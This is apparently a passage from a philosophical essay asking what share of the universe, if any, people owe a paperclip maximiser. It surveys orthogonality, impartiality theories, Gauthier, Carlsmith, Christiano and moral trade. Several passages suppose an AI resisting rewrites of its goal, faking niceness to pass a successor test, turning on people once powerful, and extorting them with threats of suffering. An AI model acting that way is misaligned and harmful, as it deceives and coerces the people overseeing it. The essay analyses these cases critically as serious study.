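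The paper's main argument is that anyone who denies this must believe that there is some goal no efficient agent could have, however it came about. They must also believe that a society would fail to build an agent with that goal even if it spent a million years and huge resources trying, and that no form of training or evolutionary process could produce one. If all superintelligences came to share one morality, so would those whose designers had foreseen this and used every trick they knew to prevent it. The paper suggests that convergence sounds plausible when we talk about "rational beings" but ridiculous when we talk about very efficient algorithms, since nobody expects a chess computer to start feeding the hungry once it gets good enough at chess.

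In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without any special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could use the same reasoning without being confused about anything. It might even predict exactly what humans would say about right and wrong. But it would choose its actions based only on how many paperclips would result, not on whether its goal was justified.

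For this reason, Yudkowsky denies that the thesis implies moral relativism. By watching a paperclip maximiser at work, we can learn what leads to paperclips but not whether paperclips are good. The thesis is compatible with moral facts and conflicts only with the stronger view that anyone who understands what is right must be motivated to do it.

The realist essay's argument depends on that stronger view, but its examples don't establish it. The man who ignores Tuesdays already cares about his own pain on every other day and can reason from that concern, whereas the paperclip agent doesn't care about pain at all. The comparison with mathematics supports the idea that the agent could discover moral facts, but someone can know that there are infinitely many prime numbers without wanting to list them. The two sides also partly address different questions. The arguments for orthogonality are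 mostly about which minds could exist, while the essay grants that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser and considers whether building something that clever would be likely to produce one. It puts the odds that the orthogonality thesis is true at about even. If the thesis is false in practice, real AI systems may end up with better goals than their makers gave them, in which case they would no longer be paperclip maximisers.

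Even if an agent discovered the moral facts and acted on them, it probably wouldn't choose an even split. If pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, then staples aren't either, and the agent would make neither. If the rival goal were human flourishing, the agent might give it everything. If a tonne of paperclips were slightly better than a tonne of staples, and value added up, the agent would make only paperclips. The moral facts would favour an even split only if they included something about division itself, such as a rule that every agent has an equal claim on resources. Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts, don't have to accept such a rule.

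### Putting oneself in the rival's place

The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive impartiality from the meaning of moral words, without relying on moral facts. According to his theory, universal prescriptivism, anyone who says "I ought to do this" prescribes an action and must prescribe the same action for every exactly similar situation, including one where they swap places with someone the action affects. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare added that we can't fully grasp what someone else prefers without forming an equally strong preference about what should happen to us if we were in their position. He concluded that anyone who makes moral judgements and thinks them through will give other people's preferences the same weight as their own, and choose whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences overall.

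Suppose the paperclip agent says that it ought to take all the matter. Hare would ask whether it accepts this prescription for a case in which it is the staple agent. It does, because it wants as many paperclips as possible in that case too.

Hare knew that some people might reason like this, and in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he discussed a fanatical Nazi who is sincerely willing to die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare later argued that if the Nazi fully took on his victims' preferences, his own could prevail only if they were stronger than all of theirs combined, and he thought that anyone with preferences that strong was very unlikely to exist. This reply assumes that understanding a preference means coming to share it in some form. But the paperclip agent could predict everything the staple agent would do without wanting any staples. If some deeper kind of understanding would make it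 want staples, it would avoid understanding them that way, for the same reason that it refuses to let anyone rewrite its goal.

Hare also accepted that someone can escape his argument by making no moral judgements. A paperclip maximiser need not make any, because it can plan, negotiate and build factories without judging that it morally ought to.

Even a maximiser that accepted Hare's method might not divide the matter evenly. The method adds up preferences, so for two agents whose utility is linear in matter, and with uniform matter, it gives the same result as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. The agent with even a slightly stronger preference gets everything.

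### An equal chance of being either agent

Harsanyi, whose theorem about combined goals applied to merged agents, also had an argument about impartiality. He imagined an observer who ranks outcomes as if they had an equal chance of being each of the people affected, with that person's circumstances and preferences. If the observer maximises expected utility, they prefer whatever gives people the highest average utility. For the two maximisers, this is

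½U_A + ½U_B

The observer maximises an equally weighted sum of the two utilities, so if both rise linearly from 0 to 1, it is indifferent between all divisions of uniform matter. With the planets and stars, the observer gives each agent the resource it uses best. The observer wants an even split of uniform matter only if both agents have diminishing returns, as with square-root utilities.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice and reached a different conclusion. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) explains that his imaginary parties don't know who they are and can't estimate the probability of being any particular person. Rawls thought they would choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He meant this for the members of a society, but applied to the two agents' shares of matter,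 it gives an even split, because any other division leaves one of them with less than half.

*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* rejects Rawls's conclusion. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Someone who wouldn't risk ending up with nothing, however good the odds, violates continuity because they consider no gamble between everything and nothing as good as getting half for sure. A linear maximiser satisfies continuity. So if the parties had a maximiser's attitude to risk and thought they were equally likely to be either agent, they would side with Harsanyi and have no preference for an even split.

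Harsanyi's method also depends on how we count the agents. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks why the observer should have an equal chance of being each agent, when the chances could depend on brain size or power. He concludes that the thought experiment strengthens our egalitarian intuitions but doesn't justify them. Equal chances also give agents a reason to copy themselves. If the paperclip agent makes one copy of itself, the observer has a two-thirds chance of being an agent that wants paperclips. Paperclips then score 2/3 per unit of matter and staples 1/3, so everything becomes paperclips. The staple agent could respond by making two copies, and the two sides might use up much of the matter this way. Copying wouldn't help under the difference principle, because a lone staple agent with less than half would still be the worst off.

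None of this gives the paperclip agent a reason to imagine that it might have been a different agent, because it knows which agent it is and what it wants.

### Satisfying everyone's preferences

Preference utilitarians hold, without relying on the thought experiment, that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Tomasik's argument for this starts with an empty universe, where nothing matters because nobody is there to care. Then Chris appears, and he cares only about building domino towers. Since his is the only ethical principle in existence, there is a sense in which it's right for him to build them. Dorothy appears next. She cares only about preventing domino towers, and she cares twice as much as Chris. Tomasik suggests giving her view twice as much consideration.

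Tomasik's argument begins, like the argument for an even split, with a universe that favours nothing. But he concludes that it's best to prevent the towers Chris wants, because Dorothy's preference outweighs his, rather than to give Chris a third of them. Tomasik also describes a natural response to moral disagreement, which is to adopt the compromise morality (X + Y)/2 when one person cares about X and another about Y. If X is the number of paperclips and Y is the number of staples, this compromise is another weighted sum, and maximising it means using all the matter for whichever product takes less metal.

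The result also depends on how we compare the strength of preferences in different minds. One option, which Armstrong called very silly, is to give every agent the same scale, from its worst possible outcome to its best. Tomasik objects by imagining an agent that can get only 62 or 63 cookies in its life. Under this rule, the extra cookie counts as much as another agent's move from days of torture to a fulfilling life. He would rather weigh preferences by their intensity, but there is no agreed way to measure how intensely a machine wants paperclips.

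A compromise between goals also depends on which agents count. Tomasik would give a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature a tiny amount of weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He is inclined to care about intelligent aliens that aren't conscious, but to care about companies only for the sake of the people in them. He also thinks a preference should count for more the longer an agent holds it. On that view, the preference of a paperclip maximiser that lasts a billion years would vastly outweigh that of a human who lives for eighty.

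These choices can reverse the outcome of a compromise. Tomasik thinks that reducing the amount of wild nature would probably spare animals a lot of suffering, while conservationists value nature for its own sake. If only he and the conservationists count, the compromise lies between their views, but if the animals that predators eat alive count equally, the conservationists' preferences barely matter. The conservationists may object that he has rigged the procedure by including the animals, though he could equally object that excluding them favours those who already have power.

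#### Possible agents and sadists

Preference utilitarians also have to decide whether to count agents that don't exist yet. Carlsmith imagines deciding whether to create Clippy, a paperclip maximiser. If the resources needed to build her could become more paperclips than she would ever make, Clippy would prefer not to exist. If that preference counts, so do the preferences of every other possible agent that doesn't mind whether it exists, and there are infinitely many, with every possible goal. Counting a preference only if its owner comes to exist avoids this problem, but then we could create Clippy instead of doing what she most wanted, and still count creating her as a benefit to her.

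A theory that treats each satisfied preference as a good in itself has another odd result. Tomasik points out that it would be an improvement to give everyone the extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4, since that preference is always satisfied. Someone who followed this theory might ignore both the paperclip agent and the staple agent and fill the universe with tiny minds whose only preference is that 2 + 2 = 4. The alternative is to value whatever existing agents want, so that creating extra preferences adds no value. Tomasik recognises that this makes it harder to decide what to do about future agents, since our choices affect which of them will exist.

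Carlsmith's main objection concerns the preferences a preference utilitarian would have to satisfy. If there were enough paperclip maximisers in distant star systems, a preference utilitarian on Earth might have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even if the maximisers never found out. If a machine kept producing AIs with randomly chosen goals, the preference utilitarian would spend their life making the world more random. A worse case involves a great many sadists, scattered across the universe, who each want someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert that none of them will ever see. If the victim's wish not to suffer is a million times as strong as one sadist's wish, a million and one sadists outweigh it.

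Carlsmith notes that refusing to count sadistic preferences would impose our will on the sadists, when the appeal of preference utilitarianism was that it didn't impose anyone's will on anyone else. He concludes that he isn't a preference utilitarian. Tomasik is more sympathetic to the theory, but in a 2013 conversation he said he might devote about 25% of his effort to satisfying everyone's preferences and the rest to what he himself values.

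### Morals by agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational agents would accept limits on how they pursue their goals, because they all do better if they cooperate. His argument seems promising for two maximisers, since it doesn't require them to care about each other or to imagine being someone else.

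Gauthier's rule for dividing the benefits is called minimax relative concession. Each agent starts by claiming the most it could get from cooperation without leaving the other worse off than if they didn't cooperate. Its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

(claim − what it gets) / (claim − what it would have without a deal)

The agents choose the deal that minimises the largest relative concession. With two agents, this gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

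Suppose there are 100 units of matter, which only A can mine and only B can refine, so neither can make anything alone. Each claims all 100 units. If A got 70, it would concede 30% of its possible gain and B would concede 70%. The larger of the two concessions is smallest at a 50–50 split, where both concede half. The table shows how this changes if the agents would have something without a deal, assuming both value matter linearly.

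| What A and B would have without a deal | Their claims | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing each | 100 and 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 20, from working alone | 80 and 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 54 and 36, from a war | 64 and 46 | 59 | 41 |

Gauthier wouldn't allow the last row, because he held that bargaining should start from a position in which nobody has gained by making someone else worse off, which rules out gains from war. He would allow the second row, so an agent that can do more by itself gets a larger share. The rule therefore gives two linear agents half each only if they would have equal amounts without a deal.

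The rule is harder to exploit than adding up preferences. If the paperclip agent makes 98 copies of itself, they all want the same paperclips and so make the same relative concession. If nobody would have anything without a deal, giving paperclips half still minimises the largest concession. Sadists also have less influence, because their victims can refuse a deal that leaves them worse off. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this one needs no common scale for the two agents' utilities.

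But an agent that could do better by fighting has little reason to accept Gauthier's starting point. If A expects 54 units from a war and Gauthier's rule gives it 50, A accepts only if B's willing cooperation is worth at least 4 more units to it. Gauthier argued that agents have no reason to keep a coerced bargain willingly, so a stronger agent that wants reliable partners should give up the advantages it could get by coercion. He also thought that rational people would become "constrained maximisers", who keep their agreements with others disposed to do the same, and he assumed that people can detect one another's dispositions better than chance. As with the agent in the box, this works only if faking honesty is hard enough.

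An agent that needs no partners has no reason to accept a compromise. Gauthier wrote that cooperation can be expected to benefit everyone only among beings whose abilities are roughly equal or complement one another, and he accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. If the paperclip agent learns to refine its own metal and no longer has anything to fear from the staple agent, the staple agent also falls outside that morality.

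## What people would owe an agent that wants only paperclips

Under a morality based on mutual benefit, people owe nothing to an agent they neither need nor fear. Suppose people hold all the power, and the paperclip maximiser can't fight them and has nothing they want. They could give it half the universe, a little of it or nothing. Unlike the maximiser, people may care about treating a weaker agent well, so their choice may not depend only on what they stand to gain.

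### Being nicer than a maximiser

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith argues that people should be "nicer than Clippy", and that this takes more than wanting something better than paperclips. Someone who only wanted to fill the universe with the most efficient form of pleasure would be as dangerous to weaker agents as the maximiser is. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so that person would also want to use everyone's atoms for something else.

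Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. His example comes from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was nice and wouldn't slaughter the aliens on his way out, even if he could, and Fridman eventually agreed.

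A nice person doesn't have to be a preference utilitarian, who gives weight only to preferences. Carlsmith wouldn't adopt the aliens' goals as his own, especially if those goals were evil and not just pointless. But he wouldn't kill, enslave or oppress the aliens, and he would help them get what they want when that took little effort or few resources. He suggests we try to be agents whom aliens would have no reason to fear if they learned they were about to create us.

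On this view, people owe a paperclip maximiser something. Carlsmith doesn't say how much help counts as a small sacrifice, but giving up half the universe is hard to describe as one.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith then imagines a society like ours with one extra group, which appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their backyards, and the richer ones own warehouses. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like a neighbour's stamp collection. Other people may think it a waste of metal, but Carlsmith calls the wish to control how others use what is properly theirs a "meddling preference", and liberal societies generally don't let people act on such wishes by force.

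Suppose the group prospers because its members are unusually productive and well coordinated. Every deal they make is voluntary and leaves the other side better off. In time they become more powerful than everyone else combined. They never break the rules, and everyone else keeps a secure holding that is enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks turning unclaimed galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes an agent that wants to do this from a group that kills everyone and takes their property. People may use force against murderers and invaders, whereas rivals for unclaimed galaxies are more like two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory. Each can try to get there first, but neither may attack the other just for wanting to use the land differently.

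In another of Carlsmith's examples, Fridman wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclippers. Nobody there suffers, few are happy, and all their resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that Fridman should mostly leave them alone. He could perhaps escape to another planet, but he shouldn't take over their government and convert their factories to something more fun. It would be different if they kept slaves or tortured anyone, including digital minds on their own computers.

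These examples support leaving other agents what they have, which is rarely half of everything. If a million people own equal shares of a territory and one of them wants only paperclips, that person keeps a millionth of it. If the paperclip lovers have fairly acquired 90%, they keep 90%. Respecting boundaries produces an even split only if the two sides already hold equal amounts.

The examples also assume that the paperclip lovers will keep respecting boundaries after they become powerful. A true maximiser would respect them only while it expected that to produce more paperclips. If people gave it half the universe, it would have the means to fight for the other half. Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society needs force to defend itself against agents that won't keep its rules, so people could be nice to a maximiser and still refuse to make it powerful.

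But keeping the agent weak might wrong it too, for example if people locked it up or rewrote its goal. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity.

### Who owns an empty galaxy

People can leave a maximiser what it owns only if they know what that is. Carlsmith admits he has no settled account of this. He asks when something becomes someone's, and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. He also asks whether a government could tax rich paperclippers to help "the multitudes of poor staple-maximizers", and leaves the question open.

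An AI that people have just built owns nothing, so respect for existing property gives it nothing. But Carlsmith also says that distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense, so people can't refuse to share them on the grounds that they already own them. Someone has to choose a rule for unclaimed matter, and different rules give very different results:

- If whoever arrives first keeps it, people get everything, because they control the spacecraft.
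- If every agent gets an equal share, one maximiser among eight billion people gets about one part in eight billion, which might still be a whole galaxy.
- If every goal gets an equal share, the maximiser gets half, but only if all human goals count as one.

Taxing according to need would be no easier. A poor person's need for money becomes less urgent as they receive more, but a linear maximiser wants its billionth galaxy as much as its first. Its need for the next galaxy would never fall below that of the person being taxed, unless people decided that wanting something that much didn't count as needing it.

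Carlsmith has another argument for giving some AIs a say. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very trustworthy superintelligence do what existing humans would want if they had reflected under better conditions. He wanted it to consult all of humanity instead of only its programmers, partly because excluding everyone else would be unfair and would make the programmers jerks. Carlsmith thinks these reasons plausibly extend to AIs that matter morally and already share the world with us. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we could exclude many humans for the same reason, and the programmers might end up consulting only themselves.

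This argument supports giving a maximiser a voice, but not necessarily giving its goal equal weight. If everyone counted equally, its wishes would count as much as one person's.

### Whether a maximiser can be well or badly off

It may be impossible to be nice to a maximiser, because it might have a goal without having welfare. Making more paperclips would then advance its goal without being good for it.

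Carlsmith is open to respecting an agent that wants only paperclips, even if it isn't conscious. He worries that our idea of consciousness may be too confused for us to use it to decide who has rights, and imagines aliens who dismiss us because our minds lack some precise feature of theirs. But if consciousness isn't required, something else has to explain why we may own laptops but not slaves. He tentatively suggests three criteria: how much of an agent something is, how sophisticated its thinking is, and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. A maximiser ranks high on the first two. Whether it would have been a good partner depends on whether it keeps agreements when nobody can enforce them.

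*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a maximiser could have welfare. It describes a civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers who enjoy making paperclips, and argues that the idea contains no contradiction. A desire for a luxury watch doesn't seem worthier in itself than a desire for a paperclip, yet getting the watch can still be good for the person who wants it. Consciousness has also arguably evolved more than once, since many people think octopuses are conscious and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm. The essay therefore suggests that consciousness may arise naturally in sufficiently complex minds. It also questions whether AIs trained largely on human data would end up with a goal as strange as making paperclips, so much of its case for sympathy concerns AIs that are less alien than the maximiser.

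Even if a maximiser has welfare, how many galaxies it should get depends on what that welfare consists of. If it consists of pleasure, people might be able to keep the maximiser happy with a tiny amount of matter, because its pleasure needn't grow with the number of paperclips. If it consists of getting what the maximiser wants, each extra galaxy benefits the maximiser as much as the last, so any reason to hand over half the universe is an equally strong reason to hand over the rest.

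### Paperclips or nothing

The LessWrong discussion *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* presents a starker choice, in which either everything alive dies except one paperclip-making AI, or the AI dies too. Readers disagreed about which was better.

One reader thought the AI could do fairly well on several theories of welfare. It would satisfy some of its desires. It would learn and grow, which some philosophers think is good for anyone, whether or not they want it. It might feel pleasure, and it would achieve a great deal in science and engineering. The reader thought its existence would be better than nothing, but far worse than the best use of the same resources.

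Another pointed out that the agent's desires could also go unsatisfied. If it had turned the whole accessible universe into paperclips but also wanted paperclips in other universes, it might be permanently frustrated. If frustrated desires count against a life, existing could be worse for it than not existing. A third compared the agent to a cow that wants to be eaten, which is better than a cow eaten against its will but still not something to wish for.

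Several readers preferred the empty universe because life might evolve there again, whereas the maximiser would probably prevent it. One preferred the maximiser because paperclips are a human invention and would serve as a memorial to humanity.

The paperclips themselves probably add little to what people would owe the agent. To test whether objects matter when no mind will ever encounter them, one reader described two lifeless planets that look the same from outside. One contains copies of every museum and library on Earth, hidden where nobody will ever find them. Another reader would choose this planet if the choice were free, but wouldn't pay five dollars for it. Anyone who agrees is unlikely to give up much for a galaxy of paperclips that only a maximiser will ever see.

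People with all the power could also settle any galaxy they didn't give to the agent. Suppose a galaxy of paperclips, together with whatever satisfaction the agent gets from it, is worth 1% as much as a galaxy of flourishing people. A galaxy of paperclips is then better than an empty one, but an even split is worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.5% of what people could achieve by keeping everything.

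### Letting an AI inherit the universe

If an AI's goals were good enough, people might be willing to give it everything. Christiano wrote a post in 2018 about when we should be happy for an AI that doesn't share our values to take over. As quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he thought many people are too ready to welcome AI descendants because they compare them to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. AIs might spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art, or an automated PepsiCo might spread through it maximising something like profit.

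*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4, describes how Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer from the question of whether it would be good to let its preferences shape the future. People might therefore have a duty not to torture a paperclip maximiser but no reason to let it shape the future.

Christiano describes a test for a good successor. People simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They check whether it is nice and, if so, give it control of the real world. A nice civilisation would, among other things, hand over its own world to a civilisation it had simulated if the alternative was to risk extinction. The test is based on the golden rule, because we might be living in someone else's simulation and hoping to pass the same test. Christiano thinks a civilisation's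 value probably doesn't depend on very detailed facts about ours, so a successor could be quite unlike us and still be worth having.

A paperclip maximiser might pass by pretending to be nice, a risk that the commentary raises for simulated civilisations. It might also sincerely follow a policy of giving up control to others if it expected to get more paperclips that way. People would then be making a bargain with it, but they would still have no reason to think its goal was worth achieving.

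Even if people found a successor that passed, Christiano would prefer to build an AI that does what humans want. People could then take their time and still hand over control later, whereas they couldn't undo a handover. He treats a good but unaligned successor as a fallback in case aligning an AI proves too difficult.

The same reasoning counts against giving a maximiser half the universe now. If people later concluded that its preferences mattered, they could give it half then. Based on Toby Ord's estimate, waiting a thousand years would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable universe.

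Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote a guest post for Forethought, argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, provided they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't qualify, since no moral argument would lead it to want anything else.

### Trading over moral views

People won't all agree about what they owe a maximiser. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) explains how people who disagree about right and wrong can still make deals. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

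In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animals, and Paul is a meat-eater who gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, because Paul gives up a small convenience to raise several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

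Opponents can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the two donations would cancel out and both people think well of Oxfam, they can each give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then sees the two political donations as together equivalent to $500 for her side, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

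Ord measures each side's gain against what would happen without a deal. A powerless maximiser gets nothing without a deal and can't offer anything in return, so moral trade gives it no claim of its own. But people who care about it could trade on its behalf. Suppose Alice thinks the maximiser deserves a galaxy, and Bob controls one he has no plans for and would rather have Alice's house by the sea. They can swap, and she can give the galaxy to the maximiser.

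Such deals require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is avoiding meat, which she could check. She also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. Ord thinks contracts can't solve this second problem. He also notes that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would usually have to break an unenforceable deal if breaking it did more good. People would have the same difficulty trusting a maximiser.

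Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Similarly, someone might build thousands of paperclip maximisers so that people like Alice would pay to look after them. Ord thinks people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good.

### What half the universe costs

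Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies moral trade to the long-term future. It considers a society in which most people have ordinary hopes for a good life and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups get a future close to the best they could imagine. The majority loses almost nothing by taking a tiny share of the universe, because it has little use for more galaxies.

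Two groups can also use the same resources for both their goals, as with the staple that holds a paperclip. People who care only about pleasure and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

Compromise works less well between people with linear values who don't discount the future. Each wants every galaxy used in one particular way, so they are unlikely to find a use that is close to the best on both views. Having similar values may not help. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, they may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Without a trade, someone with linear values loses value in exact proportion to the share of the universe they give up.

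Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach. Some people value each additional galaxy as much as the last, while others need only one to get everything they want and don't mind what happens to the rest.

| Given to the maximiser | Value left for people with linear values | Value left for people who need one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 99.9999999% | 100% |
| 1% of the galaxies | 99% | 100% |
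| Half | 50% | 100% |
| All but one galaxy | 0.0000001% | 100% |

People have no particular reason to choose an even split, whether they have linear values or need only one galaxy. Those with linear values would lose half of everything they could have achieved. They might give the maximiser a galaxy or two out of niceness, but they would need a much stronger reason to give it half. People who need only one galaxy would lose nothing from an even split, but they have no reason to stop at half, since they could give the maximiser almost twice as much and be equally satisfied.

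Since nobody knows which moral view is right, Forethought recommends giving at least a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. This would take very few resources, and the future could then be close to ideal on many different views. It wouldn't help the maximiser, because its goal is so hard to satisfy. One galaxy could be turned into an immense number of paperclips, but that would still be only a billionth of what the maximiser wanted.

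Distant galaxies may also be in greater demand than people's current wishes suggest. As people become millions of times richer, Forethought expects them to satisfy their more limited wants and then spend the rest on whatever they can't get enough of. Their reasons need not be altruistic: someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences, these altruists would make up only about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. The timing of a deal therefore matters, because people might willingly give up distant galaxies today in return for a comfortable life, but want those galaxies for themselves once they were rich.

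### When a gift becomes a weapon

Threats could undo much of the benefit of compromise. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, the world is probably worse by his standards than if she had never existed.

A paperclip maximiser could make the same kind of threat even if people gave it only one galaxy. It could threaten to fill that galaxy with suffering unless they gave it more. It doesn't object to suffering, and it would get more paperclips if people gave in. So giving away a galaxy that people would barely miss could lead to large losses, unless they could limit what the maximiser did there or credibly refuse to give in.

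Even rare threats could do great harm if bad things matter more than good ones. Suppose a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. If agents used 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats, the suffering there would more than cancel the happiness in the other 99%. If nobody carried out a threat, the people with the best values might still lose most of their resources to extortion, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves.

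Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that others are reluctant to publish on them because learning about them can make threats more likely. It doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. It still thinks people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. If people succeeded, it expects trade could produce a mostly great future on every kind of moral view it considers except the linear ones.
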